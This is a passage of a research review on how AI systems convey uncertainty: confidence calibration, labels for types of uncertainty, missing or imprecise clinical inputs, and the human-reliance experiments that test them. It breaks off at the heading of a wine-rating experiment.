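All of this assumes the score is roughly calibrated, meaning that outputs given 70% are right about 70% of the time. To see what happens when it isn't, suppose a person can either accept a system's output or pay for a check that shows whether it is right. Accepting a wrong output costs 1, and the check costs 0.25. She should accept outputs with more than a 75% chance of being right and check the rest.

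A biased score leads to a worse decision only if her threshold lies between the stated confidence and the true accuracy. If the system states 80% but is right only 70% of the time, she accepts and loses 0.30 on average, when she would have lost 0.25 by checking. If it states 70% but is right 80% of the time, she checks and loses 0.25, when she would have lost 0.20 on average by accepting. If it states 95% but is right 85% of the time, the error does no harm, because she should accept either way.

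Even a modest bias in an AI's stated confidence can make people's decisions worse. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people to say which of three cities a photograph showed. Participants answered, saw an AI's suggestion with a confidence percentage, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average stated confidence differed between groups.

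| Average stated confidence | True accuracy | Rate of adopting the advice | Gain in participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | 70% | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 70% | 70% | 7.2 points |

Overstating confidence by ten points removed about 39% of the benefit, and understating it by ten points removed about 45%. Participants with the overconfident AI followed more wrong advice, and only 26% of them noticed the bias. Those with the underconfident AI rejected more correct advice, and only 29% noticed. The three groups reported about the same trust in the AI, so a survey of their attitudes would not have revealed the problem.

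In a second experiment with another 126 participants, Li and colleagues told people whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave feedback on every practice task. About three quarters of participants now recognized the bias, and those with the overconfident AI followed less wrong advice. But they also rejected more right advice, and overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Knowing that the scores were ten points too high, they could have subtracted ten points, but they lost trust in the AI's answers, which were as accurate as before.

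### Calibration is not enough

A system that gives every output a confidence score of 70% and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its score doesn't help people decide which outputs to accept. To be useful for that decision, the score must also discriminate, meaning that right outputs tend to get higher scores than wrong ones.

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, with advice from a simulated AI that was right on half of them and labelled its confidence high, medium or low. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw advice with scores that the researchers call calibrated, but by only 2 percentage points with miscalibrated scores.

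Fregosi and colleagues, however, use "calibrated" to mean that the AI had high confidence when it was right and low confidence when it was wrong. A system that did this reliably could correct all its mistakes on yes-or-no questions by switching its low-confidence answers. Real systems with well-calibrated scores are still wrong in some high-confidence cases and right in many low-confidence ones. In the "miscalibrated" cases, the AI always had high confidence when it was wrong and low confidence when it was right. The gap between 20 points and 2 is therefore better read as the difference between the best and worst possible signals. The puzzles also came in a fixed order, with each puzzle always in the same condition, so some of the gap may come from differences in difficulty.

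### Can people learn to correct a biased score?

People can, in principle, correct for a constant bias in a system's confidence scores. Someone who notices that 80% usually means 60% can adjust for the difference. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people do this. Each of 200 participants watched 50 brief animations of coloured dots. After each one, they saw an AI's judgement of which colour had the most dots, together with its confidence, and guessed whether the AI was right. They immediately learned whether their guess was correct. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning what the confidence scores meant.

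| The AI's confidence | Correct guesses in trials 1–10 | Correct guesses in trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Within 50 trials, people learned to correct for confidence scores that were too high or too low. Reversed scores were much harder to correct for, and 44% of the people who got them never learned to use them well, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups.

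Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple equation. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at 50% and grows as p approaches 100%. In their model,

log-odds of perceived accuracy = b + w × log-odds of stated confidence

where b is a person's general trust in the AI and w is how strongly the person responds to changes in its confidence. Each outcome that surprises the person shifts both numbers. In the overconfident condition, b fell from 0.62 to −1.9, while w rose from roughly 0.5 to about 2.8. At the start, then, a stated confidence of 50% led people to expect the AI to be right about 65% of the time, and 80% led them to expect about 80%. By the end, they took 50% to mean about 13%, and 80% to mean about 88%. So they did more than discount the scores across the board. They learned to distrust middling scores and to trust high ones.

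The conditions were unusually favourable, though. The scores separated right from wrong answers so well that an ideal observer could have guessed correctly 97% of the time. Participants got immediate feedback and had no opinion of their own to weigh against the AI's. The bias was also large. In the overconfident condition, the AI's stated confidence averaged close to 70%, but it was right half the time.

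Smaller biases take much longer to detect. Suppose a system states 80% confidence and is right 70% of the time. After 50 cases, chance would typically shift the observed accuracy by six or seven points, and it takes more than 80 cases to distinguish a ten-point gap clearly from chance. A clinician who learns outcomes months later, or never learns them for patients she did not treat, may not see enough outcomes to detect the bias. The need for so many cases may also help explain why so few participants in the first city-photograph experiment noticed a ten-point bias.

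### How well calibrated are current language models?

Older language models were mostly overconfident, as Kim and colleagues noted in 2024, and the doubt they expressed in ordinary wording was a poor guide to their accuracy. More recently, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied three OpenAI models (GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5) in a puzzle where a person describes a piece and the model has to pick it out of 24.

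Engineers commonly get a confidence score from a language model either by reading off the probability it assigned to the words of its answer or by asking it separately how likely each option is. For GPT-4.1, the first method gave an average confidence of 97% in the chosen answers, and the second gave 55%. The model was right 53% of the time.

The close match between 55% and 53% makes the model's confidence look better calibrated than it is, because overconfidence on some answers can cancel underconfidence on others. Researchers therefore group answers into bands by confidence, measure the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers. This average, called the expected calibration error, was 0.44 for the answer probabilities and 0.15 for the confidence the model gave when asked. The second figure is much better, but it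 still means an average gap of about 15 percentage points between confidence and accuracy.

With either method, the scores only weakly separated right answers from wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher score about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For all three models, Poelitz and colleagues also tested how well errors could be predicted from how widely a model spread its belief over the pieces. The results ranged from 55% to 66% on the same scale. Flagging the more uncertain half of the answers would have caught 57% to 68% of the mistakes, but also 41% to 48% of the right answers.

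The models' uncertainty also responded to some kinds of difficulty but not others. As the person's instructions went from very specific to vague, errors rose from 0% to 77%, and uncertainty rose too. When the researchers added similar-looking pieces, errors rose from 19% to 50%, but uncertainty barely changed. A model often settled on the wrong lookalike with almost the same confidence as before, instead of dividing its belief among the lookalikes. The study tested one company's models on one puzzle, so its results are weak evidence about other tasks, such as answering medical questions. They do show that a model's confidence can be sensible on average even when the model misses a whole class of its own mistakes.

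Poelitz and colleagues then asked 210 people to read records of the game and decide whether to accept the AI's moves. Only one of the five groups could see the AI's board, and the other four saw different messages.

| Message | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| With a precise description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% |
| With the description, and doubt on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
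| With the description, and doubt where the model itself was uncertain | 60% | 50% |

Expressing doubt helped a great deal when the researchers used the true answers to choose which moves to express doubt about. When they used the model's own uncertainty instead, people accepted slightly fewer wrong moves than with the description alone, but many fewer right ones. In this study, that uncertainty was no better than chance at distinguishing right moves from wrong ones. The comparison using the model's uncertainty was exploratory but more realistic, because a deployed system doesn't have the true answers.

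### What the number leaves out

When a system expresses doubt without giving a reason, people guess at one. Kim and colleagues asked 186 people who had seen phrases of doubt why they thought the AI had expressed uncertainty. Of these, 102 thought that the AI had been unable to answer that particular question, for instance because it found conflicting sources or none at all. Ten thought that the question was inherently hard, and a few suspected that the AI was avoiding liability or trying to seem more human. All of these guesses were wrong, since the researchers had inserted the phrases themselves. But the guesses would lead to different behaviour, because people have a reason to read the sources if they suspect a conflict, and a reason to ignore the phrase if they take it for a legal disclaimer.

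Even a perfectly calibrated confidence score is not enough for a user to decide what to do next, because two answers with the same 60% score can call for different actions. If her question was vague, she should reword it, but if good sources disagree, she should read them or put off the decision.

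## Does naming the type of uncertainty change how people use advice?

The shortest reason a system can give for low confidence is the type of uncertainty involved. Holstein and colleagues give the example of an aunt who sells houses in the country. A relative asks her what a luxury home in the city is worth, and she gives a wide price range. She might say that such prices vary a lot or that she has never priced a home like this one. The range is the same either way, but the relative has more reason to consult a city agent if the aunt lacks experience than if the market itself is unpredictable.

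Few experiments have tested whether people respond to the type of uncertainty named in AI advice, and their results conflict. Research on human advisers is older and more extensive, but it mostly measures what people think of the adviser, not how closely they follow the advice.

### Labelling a price range

In their first experiment, Holstein and colleagues recruited 80 Americans online. Each estimated the prices of 12 houses from the number of bedrooms and bathrooms, the living space and the median income of the area. After each estimate, participants saw a price range from an AI and could revise their answer. Half saw the range attributed to "data uncertainty" and half to "knowledge uncertainty", the researchers' plain-language names for aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Each range extended between 3% and 90% on either side of its midpoint, with an average of about 45% in both groups.

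Before the task, a tutorial explained where the type of uncertainty comes from, how to reduce it and what it means for the AI's advice. Participants then took a comprehension check and could continue only if they answered everything correctly. Anyone who gave a wrong answer saw an explanation and had one more attempt. The researchers also excluded anyone who failed an attention check. The 80 people in the analysis therefore understood the labels better than most users of a real system would, so ignorance of the terms is unlikely to explain a weak effect.

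Reliance fell as the ranges got wider. The researchers' regression gives these weights of advice when the participant's first estimate lay outside the AI's range:

| Width of the range | "Data uncertainty" | "Knowledge uncertainty" |
|---|---|---|
| ±10% | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| ±45% | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| ±90% | 0.57 | 0.42 |

The gap between the labels seems to grow with the width of the range, but this trend is not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Holstein and colleagues say so when they report the result, but they later conclude without qualification that reliance fell more steeply under knowledge uncertainty, which is a stronger claim than the data support.

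Their main evidence that the label made no difference is also weaker than it looks. They report a difference of only 0.003 in the weight of advice (p = 0.95). But their regression lets the effect of the label vary with the width of the range, so 0.003 is the estimated difference when the range has zero width and there is no uncertainty to explain. At the average width, the estimated difference is about 0.08, as the table shows.

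How far participants moved toward the AI's estimate depended far more on whether their first estimate fell inside the AI's range than on the label. Suppose the AI's midpoint is $300,000 and its range is ±45%, or $165,000 to $435,000. A participant who had guessed $150,000 would typically move about two thirds of the way to the midpoint. One who had guessed $200,000 would move only about 30% of the way, apparently because the range seemed to confirm the guess. A wider range is more likely to contain any given guess, so the AI's uncertainty can make people feel that their guess was confirmed. The effect of falling inside the range was similar under both labels.

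### Splitting the uncertainty into two parts

Users might find the type of uncertainty more meaningful when they can see both types and compare them. Holstein and colleagues tested this with another 80 participants, who each priced 16 homes. Half saw only a price range, while the other half also saw each type of uncertainty rated as very low, low, high or very high. Everyone first took a four-part tutorial on both types, with a comprehension check after each part. As before, the researchers excluded people who failed twice.

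The ratings barely changed how much participants relied on the advice, on average. The mean weight of advice was 0.475 for participants who saw only the range and 0.446 for those who also saw the two ratings (p = 0.315).

An exploratory analysis did find that participants who saw the ratings rejected the advice outright more often than the others when data uncertainty was high or very high (p = 0.026 after correction for multiple tests). The result for knowledge uncertainty was similar but just missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). Holstein and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people evaluated the advice more critically.

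The phrase "very high" might explain the extra rejections, rather than the naming of a type of uncertainty. Participants in one group read that some part of the uncertainty was "very high", while the others had to judge from the prices how wide the range was. Rating the total uncertainty as "very high", without mentioning its type, might have had the same effect. No group saw such a rating, so the experiment can't separate the effect of naming a type from the effect of describing the size of the uncertainty in words.

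The comparison between the types has a similar problem. Participants who saw the ratings relied on the advice less as either type of uncertainty increased. When the first estimate lay outside the range, very high data uncertainty lowered the weight of advice by 0.27 compared with very low uncertainty, and very high knowledge uncertainty lowered it by 0.24. The average weight was 0.88 when both ratings were very low and 0.18 when both were very high. In at least half of the responses where both were very high, participants ignored the advice completely. But the researchers calculated both ratings from the total uncertainty, so a home with high ratings also tended to have a wide range. Participants could have produced this whole pattern by looking only at the range.

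### What the null results show

It was reasonable for participants in the first experiment to ignore the label. Every midpoint missed the true price by three quarters of the stated margin, whether the AI attributed its uncertainty to the data or to its own knowledge, so the label gave no further information about accuracy. Participants also couldn't act on it by consulting another agent or looking up similar sales, as the aunt's relative could. By the standard of decision theory, the label therefore had no value to them.

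This would also hold for a real system if its stated range correctly reflected both types of uncertainty. Users should then rely equally on its advice about two homes with the same range, and the type of uncertainty would matter only for what to do next. Real ranges are less dependable. Holstein and colleagues point out that a model's estimate of natural variation may also be poor in unfamiliar cases. A warning about limited knowledge could then be a sign that the range itself is probably wrong, which would justify relying on it less.

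The second experiment came closer to that situation. The researchers made the AI's errors grow with its knowledge uncertainty, to imitate a real model. If two homes had equally wide ranges, the AI's estimate was therefore likely to be further off for the one with more knowledge uncertainty. Participants could have made better estimates by giving knowledge uncertainty more weight than data uncertainty, but they showed no sign of doing so. The estimated reductions were slightly larger for data uncertainty, though the difference was well within chance. Participants who had not inferred the pattern from the tutorial would have needed to see many true prices to discover it.

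Both experiments were also too small to rule out an effect large enough to matter in practice. For the second experiment, a rough calculation from the variation among participants puts the effect of the two ratings on the average weight of advice between a reduction of 0.11 and an increase of 0.05. If the AI's estimate is $100,000 above a person's own, a reduction of 0.11 lowers the person's final answer by $11,000. An experiment of this size would usually miss a smaller effect. The data from the first experiment are compatible with no difference between the labels, but also with reliance falling twice as fast under knowledge uncertainty as under data uncertainty.

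Holstein and colleagues also analyzed only how much participants relied on the AI, and they acknowledge that they did not examine whether that reliance was appropriate or whether participants made better estimates. This matters most for the extra rejections, since people who know little about local house prices may have kept guesses that were worse than the AI's estimates. The researchers knew the true prices and paid a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants, so reanalyzing the existing data could show whether the ratings helped.

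### Evidence that the type matters

A larger experiment did find a difference. Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2026), in *More Than Confidence Scores*, had 240 people predict health insurance costs with an AI's help. Showing either type of uncertainty lowered reliance compared with showing the prediction alone, and uncertainty from randomness in the data lowered it more than uncertainty from the model's limited knowledge. The abstract doesn't give the size of these effects, so it's hard to say how much the type mattered in practice.

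This result differs from the trend in the first house-price experiment, where knowledge uncertainty seemed to lower reliance more. It fits better with the second, where the estimates suggested that data uncertainty lowered reliance slightly more. But neither house-price result was statistically significant, so *More Than Confidence Scores* differs from those experiments mainly in finding a clear effect.

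Asrzad and colleagues found that participants followed the system less when it communicated uncertainty, but were slightly more satisfied with it and considered it more useful. Neither result shows whether the predictions became more accurate.

*Layers of Uncertainty* (Asrzad, Tripathi and Li, 2025) appears to describe the same experiment, with the same task and number of participants. This earlier account adds that trust fell when uncertainty was high, but rose above trust in the bare prediction when uncertainty was low. It uses "trust" for what the later paper mostly calls behavioural reliance. It also attributes epistemic uncertainty to limited or biased data, whereas the later paper attributes it to limits in what the model has learned. A participant might well react differently to "our data are biased" than to "the model has seen few cases like yours".

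Evidence from clinicians is more about the amount of uncertainty information than its type. Jaki, Jussupow and Benlian (2025), in *Uncertainty-Awareness in AI-Augmented Decision-Making*, gave 101 healthcare professionals and advanced medical students diagnostic recommendations from an AI with no information about uncertainty, a moderate amount or a large amount. The moderate and large amounts both improved participants' understanding of how the system behaves and had a favourable effect on mental effort. The large amount did not make the system seem more transparent.

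Jaki and colleagues conclude that a moderate amount of information best supports appropriate reliance. They base this on a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Better understanding and the change in mental effort both predicted more appropriate reliance, while perceived transparency did not. The experimenters randomized the amount of information but not understanding, so participants who understood the system better may also have been better diagnosticians, which would produce part of the same pattern. With only about 34 people per group, the study justifies testing moderate explanations against longer ones in clinical work, but it is too small to establish whether clinicians should see the type of uncertainty.

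### Human advisers who are unsure

Psychologists studied how listeners react to expressions of doubt long before these experiments. Kahneman and Tversky proposed in 1982 that people attribute uncertainty either to their own minds or to the outside world. Speakers can signal the difference through their choice of pronoun, with "I am uncertain" placing the doubt in themselves and "It is uncertain" placing it in the situation.

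The choice of pronoun can affect how much confidence a listener demands. In *There is a 60% probability, but I am 70% certain*, Løhre and Teigen (2016) asked people how sure someone should be before advising a patient to take a new treatment. Participants considered 60% enough when the statement was about the world but wanted about 69% when it was about the speaker's own certainty, according to the summary by Juanchich, Gourdon-Kanhukamwe and Sirota (2017) in *“I am uncertain” vs “It is uncertain”*. If listeners treat an AI the same way, a confidence score of 65% could be enough for them to act when it is worded as a statement about the world, but not when it is worded as the AI's own certainty.

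Expressing uncertainty in the first person can also make someone seem less competent. Løhre and Teigen (2020), in *How to admit uncertainty and still be trusted*, had 259 people read about leaders choosing between two options, such as two innovation projects. Participants rated leaders who said "It is uncertain" 0.97 standard deviations more competent than those who said "I am uncertain", a large difference for a small change in wording. Løhre and Teigen (2023), in *When leaders disclose uncertainty*, report a smaller overall effect of 0.45 across a series of experiments, with a plausible range from 0.16 to 0.74. When asked directly, the participants said that leaders should be open about uncertainty, yet they still rated leaders lower for admitting it in the first person.

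By analogy, people should lose more trust in an AI that attributes its uncertainty to its own limited knowledge than in one that attributes it to randomness. This prediction matches the non-significant trend in the first house-price experiment but contradicts Asrzad and colleagues' finding. There are several reasons to doubt the analogy.

Changing the pronoun in a statement of uncertainty is different from changing the type of uncertainty it expresses. Fox and Ülkümen (2017), in *Comment on Løhre & Teigen (2016)*, asked 192 people to rate eight ways of saying that rain was 80% likely. Replacing "I am" or "I think" with "It is" or "There is" made a statement seem about one point more objective on a four-point scale. It did not change whether people thought the speaker was reading today's particular signs or reasoning from how often such signs lead to rain. The researchers associate the first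 with epistemic uncertainty and the second with aleatoric uncertainty. Replacing "certain" or "sure" with "probability" or "chance" did change which kind of reasoning people inferred, but by only 0.13 points.

An earlier paper by the same group, *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty*, likewise separates uncertainty about what one could know from uncertainty due to chance. Løhre and Teigen disagree with Fox and Ülkümen and maintain that the pronoun does indicate where the uncertainty comes from. The dispute matters for designers because an AI can describe a gap in its knowledge without saying "I", for example by stating that its training data contain few similar houses. If Fox and Ülkümen are right, that message could convey the correct type of uncertainty without the loss of credibility that follows "I am uncertain".

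The speaker's expertise can also reverse the effect. Juanchich and colleagues found that listeners considered experts more knowledgeable when the experts expressed doubt in the first person, whereas lay speakers came across better with impersonal wording. They also describe an older, unpublished study by Fox and Malle. When choosing whom to follow, most people in that study preferred a professor who stated a personal level of certainty, but they preferred an undergraduate who stated a probability about the world. Perhaps people want to hear an expert's own judgement but want facts from a novice. If so, the effect of "knowledge uncertainty" may depend on whether users see the AI as an expert, which could easily differ between two experiments with different tasks.

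People also distinguish between an adviser who is unsure and advice that describes an uncertain outcome. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies with 4,806 participants, who judged advisers less favourably for saying they were "not sure" than for sounding confident. Participants did not mark advisers down for giving a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, and when choosing between two advisers, they more often picked the one whose advice was uncertain. One exception, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, was that participants disliked it when an adviser who seemed confident added the word "probably".

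A range can even make advice more persuasive. In all but one of the studies by Gaertig and Simmons (2023), people were more likely to choose an adviser's forecast over their own when it came with a confidence interval, though not every increase was statistically significant. Participants in the study by Asrzad and colleagues, however, relied less on the AI when it communicated uncertainty. Both results could occur if people who see a single number guess how precise it is. A range narrower than they guessed should then increase their reliance, and a wider one should reduce it. This explanation fits the finding in *Layers of Uncertainty* that low uncertainty raised trust and high uncertainty lowered it.

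Most of these studies did not measure whether people relied on the advice, and a person might think less of an adviser but still use the adviser's number. The chatbot experiment by Kim and colleagues did measure reliance, but its comparison of "I'm not sure" with "It's not clear" was inconclusive.

### Which explanations could an experiment test?

The experiments on AI advice differ in task, wording, comparison group and sample size, so comparing them cannot show which of these differences explains why their results differ. New experiments could test most of these factors by changing one at a time.

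Chance is the easiest explanation to rule out. If participants vary as much as they did in the second house-price experiment, detecting a difference of 0.05 in the weight of advice would take about 210 people per group, roughly five times as many as Holstein and colleagues had. If a study of that size repeated their first experiment and found no difference, a designer could reasonably conclude that the label alone has little effect on reliance.

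Alternatively, people may ignore labels that don't predict accuracy but use ones that do. To test this, researchers could give one group an AI that makes larger errors under knowledge uncertainty and another an AI whose errors depend only on the width of the range. Both groups would see the true price after each answer. If this explanation is right, the label should gradually start to affect how people use the advice, but only in the first group. If it never does, even after many cases with clear feedback, it is more likely that people don't understand the distinction or don't think to use it.

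Wording is a plausible cause too. Someone who reads "data uncertainty" may think that the data contain mistakes, when the researchers mean that similar houses sell for different prices. Specialists also use the terms inconsistently. *Position* (2025), which calls for a reassessment of how researchers measure uncertainty, finds that popular definitions of the two types directly contradict each other. An experiment could compare the technical labels with concrete sentences, such as "Houses like this one sell for very different prices" and "The system has seen few houses like this one". Because the comprehension checks show only that people could recall the tutorial, the experiment could also test whether participants understood the message by asking them afterwards what they thought was wrong.

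Holstein and colleagues suggest that people treat knowledge uncertainty as a judgment of the AI itself when it appears alone, but as one part of the total uncertainty when it appears beside data uncertainty. They infer this by comparing two experiments that also differed in the number of houses, the tutorial and the way the AI's errors arose. A direct test would randomly assign people to see one type or both, with the same houses and ranges. It should also include a group that sees only a verbal rating of the total uncertainty, to test whether words like "very high" caused the extra rejections.

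Perhaps the largest gap is that participants in the AI experiments could only keep or revise their answers, not gather more information. In a second experiment by Løhre and Teigen, described in the 2020 paper, 221 people read about leaders who either made a choice or postponed it to gather more information. Participants rated those who postponed as more competent, and "I am uncertain" no longer carried a significant penalty. That null result is weak evidence, because the penalty was also small and non-significant for leaders who chose immediately. A more telling result is that participants expected more information to resolve the leader's own doubt but not doubt about the world.

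People therefore seem to understand roughly what each type of uncertainty implies for the next step. A fairer test of the labels would let participants pay a small fee for a second opinion from a model trained on more houses of the same kind. The second opinion would help when the AI had been trained on too few such houses, but would waste money when their prices simply varied. If the labels improve decisions, participants should pay the fee more often in the first case than in the second, even if the average weight of advice stays the same.

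## What happens when people are told that input data are missing or unreliable?

"The blood test result is missing" is far more concrete than a label such as "knowledge uncertainty", which leaves users to work out what to do. Clinicians already know what the test measures and how to order it. But no published experiment seems to have compared people's decisions with and without a notice that a value is missing. Most of the evidence consists of clinicians' opinions, and in the most detailed experiment on unreliable inputs, the researchers told every participant which inputs were unreliable.

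### What a system can do without the value

Without the blood test, the patient from the first section has a 30% chance of disease. A positive result would raise that to 90%, and a negative one would lower it to 10%. A system that normally uses the test has roughly four options.

| What the system does | What the clinician might see | What she can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to estimate | "No estimate: blood test missing" | That the rest of the record points to about 30% |
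| Imputes silently | "10%" | That the system assumed a negative test |
| Imputes and says so | "10%, assuming a negative blood test" | What the estimate would be after a positive test |
| Uses a method that works without the value | "30%" | That a missing test could change the estimate |

A model that refuses to make a prediction when input data are missing deprives the clinician of a sound estimate. Stempfle, James and colleagues (2024) point out in *Handling missing values in clinical machine learning* that refusing can also leave many patients without any prediction in settings where records are often incomplete.

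*A computerised decision support system for cardiovascular risk management* describes a dashboard that doctors in Utrecht used inside their live patient records. Its risk formulas needed some values that the records lacked, such as a blood marker of inflammation, so the developers filled those gaps with the mean. Imputation like this keeps the system running, but a doctor could easily mistake an average for a measurement unless the screen marks it.

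A better way to impute a missing value is to use the rest of the patient's record. Haitjema, Nijman and colleagues (2024), in *The use of imputation in clinical decision support systems*, tested a method that stores the average of each risk factor and how the factors vary together, then uses these to estimate the most likely missing value from the patient's known values. But a single most likely value still has the fault shown in the table.

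Drawing several plausible values usually avoids this. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, which covers hospitalized COVID-19 patients, draws five values for each gap and suggests reporting the resulting range of risks with the average. For the patient here, five draws would usually include both positive and negative tests, so the range would run from 10% to 90%. But about 24% of the time, all five draws would be negative, and the screen would show 10% with no range.

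*Comparing imputation approaches to handle systematically missing inputs in risk calculators* also replaces the single number with a spread of risks, using a cardiovascular risk calculator and data on 359 women from a gynaecology department in Bern. The researchers recommend the result as a first indication, not as a substitute for the full calculation.

Any imputed value can be wrong in a predictable direction. Common methods assume that patients who are missing a result resemble patients who have one and whose records are otherwise similar. This assumption fails if doctors skip the blood test for patients who look well. A patient without a result is then less likely to test positive than her record suggests, and imputation will overstate her risk. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random".

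Some models need no imputation. A decision tree sorts patients by a series of variables, and if one is missing, it can substitute another that usually sorts them the same way. Other models treat "missing" as a value, so they can learn that patients without a particular test tend to be healthier. That pattern might not hold in a hospital where doctors order the test for everyone. Both kinds of model return an ordinary-looking estimate, so the clinician still needs a separate message to know that data are missing.

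To be useful, that message should also convey how much the gap matters. *Handling Missing Values in Local Post-hoc Explainability* (Cinquini, Giannotti and colleagues) adapts LIME, a popular explanation method, to records with missing values. LIME approximates a complicated model with a simple one around a single case, and reports how much each input contributed to the prediction. The adapted version does this for missing inputs too. In tests on data sets with values removed at random, its explanations still matched the underlying model well.

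But a missing value can be the main source of uncertainty even when it contributes nothing to the prediction, and an ordinary list of contributions doesn't show this. Running the blood test would move the patient's estimate by 20 or 60 points, even if the missing result had not raised or lowered it.

### What clinicians say they want

Stempfle and colleagues surveyed French trauma clinicians in July and August 2024. They approached 214 people at 29 centres; 55 responded and 20 finished the survey. It described a patient with no haemoglobin result and asked whether the patient would develop haemorrhagic shock, which is life-threatening and caused by blood loss. The clinicians saw three simple models with similar accuracy: a points-based risk score, a logistic regression and a decision tree.

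The researchers then told the clinicians that the average haemoglobin among women in the data was 12.7 g/dl. Almost all of the 23 who answered said this made no difference to their decision. One objected that each patient is unique.

This may not be a rejection of imputation, because the question was about an average, and doctors already know what an ordinary haemoglobin value looks like. Learning that the model had *used* 12.7 would be more informative, because the doctor would then know that the prediction assumes an ordinary value for a patient who may be bleeding heavily.

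Several clinicians wanted to be told how a system handles missing data. One wanted any imputation to be "clearly indicated, ideally with the associated uncertainty", so that users could compare predictions with and without it. Another would accept a decision tree's substitute question if the screen marked the substitution. A third wanted a simple explanation of how the system treats the missing value and how that affects the result, which is roughly what a good stated reason for low confidence would include.

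The clinicians' preferences between methods were less consistent. When Stempfle and colleagues asked directly, most clinicians preferred to estimate the missing value themselves from the rest of the record. But when they had to mark their favourite method for each model, they most often chose mean imputation and substitute questions for the risk score and the decision tree (about 35–40% of the choices). Mean imputation relies on an average, which the clinicians had just dismissed as irrelevant. Some also chose substitute questions for the logistic regression, where the method makes little sense. These answers are a weak basis for designing a system, especially since fewer than one in ten of the people approached completed the survey.

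Haitjema and colleagues studied how 17 clinicians at a Utrecht hospital reacted to a working cardiovascular risk calculator. The clinicians used it for three patients with missing data, and 13 completed all the questionnaires. For each patient, they first guessed the missing values, then saw the imputed values and the resulting risk, and finally saw the true values.

The clinicians generally found the imputed values realistic. All of them did for blood pressure, but only 47% did for the number of years since the patient's first cardiovascular event. They were much less happy to use the imputed values.

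| What was missing | Comfortable predicting risk from imputed values | Later accepted the difference from the true risk | Would use imputation to choose treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure and an inflammation marker | 67% | 80% | 18% |
| Inflammation marker, cholesterol and years since first event | 29% | 23% | 8% |
| Blood pressure, diabetes and use of anti-clotting drugs | 18% | 92% | 15% |

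For the third patient, clinicians' comfort with the estimate was a poor guide to its accuracy. Hardly any of them were comfortable with it beforehand, yet nearly all found its error acceptable once they knew the true values. The system had expressed its uncertainty about diabetes and medication as probabilities, which the clinicians found inconvenient. This may have put them off an estimate that was good enough, but with only one patient of each kind it's impossible to be sure.

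Confidence intervals mostly lowered comfort further, and the clinicians judged them too wide for reliable decisions. This was probably due in part to the study's design. Haitjema and colleagues chose patients with a risk of about 15%, the usual threshold for treatment with this calculator, so even a fairly narrow interval would include risks that call for treatment and risks that don't. The same interval around a risk of 40% might not have concerned the clinicians.

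If the patient had been in the hospital, the clinicians would have measured everything except the inflammation marker. For a patient at home, they would have phoned to ask about diabetes or medication, but only missing cholesterol values seemed worth a visit. These choices suggest that clinicians see a missing value more as something to obtain than as a reason to trust the estimate less.

Neither study measured decisions. Haitjema and colleagues state that they did not design theirs to test the effect on decision-making, and in both studies every clinician knew which values were missing. The results show that clinicians want imputed values marked, but not whether marking them helps clinicians treat patients better.

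### Carrying measurement error into an explanation

Sometimes a value is present but imprecise. Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021), in *Show or Suppress?*, studied this with a system that rates red wine from 0 to 100 using five chemical properties. It explains each rating by listing how many points each property added or removed. The list comes from LIME, which approximates the model near the wine in question by a weighted sum:

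contribution of a property = weight × reading

If the reading may be off by some amount, the contribution may be off too:

uncertainty of the contribution = size of the weight × uncertainty of the reading

Suppose each percentage point of alcohol adds 1.2 points to a wine's score, and the alcohol reading could be off by 1.0 percentage point. Alcohol's contribution is then uncertain by ±1.2 points. If each gram per litre of vinegar taint lowers the score by 4.5 points, and that reading could be off by 0.2 grams per litre, its contribution is uncertain by ±0.9 points. Independent errors partly cancel, so the total score is uncertain by ±√(1.2² + 0.9²) = ±1.5 points. Wang and colleagues estimated such ranges by simulating many readings with random errors.

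Their first approach, "Show", displays these figures. A user who sees ±1.2 next to alcohol and ±0.9 next to vinegar taint can tell which measurement contributes most to the doubt about the score. This is close to stating a reason, and it also shows how much each cause matters.

"Suppress" instead changes the explanation so that it depends less on imprecise readings. Ordinary LIME picks weights that make the explanation's score match the model's score for similar wines. Wang and colleagues added a penalty and picked the weights that minimize

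mismatch with the model + λ × sum over properties of (weight × measurement error)²

The penalty is zero for a property measured exactly, and it quadruples when the measurement error doubles. A larger λ pushes the weights of imprecise properties closer to zero, and other properties partly replace them. In one example, the contribution of alcohol fell from +2.5 to +1.3 and that of vinegar taint shrank from −1.2 to −0.5, while that of sulphites rose from +0.9 to +1.4. The total rose only slightly, from 2.3 to 2.6 points above the average wine.

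The model still relies on the alcohol reading as much as before, so the suppressed explanation understates the influence of the least reliable input. Wang and colleagues defend the method with simulations of fluctuating readings, in which the suppressed explanation's score often stayed closer to the model's score for the original reading, particularly where the ordinary explanation had matched the model poorly. But they concede that suppression may mislead users about which inputs matter, and they recommend offering both explanations. They also retrained the model to depend less on imprecise readings, which largely removes the mismatch, but they didn't give the retrained model to participants.

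### The wine experiment

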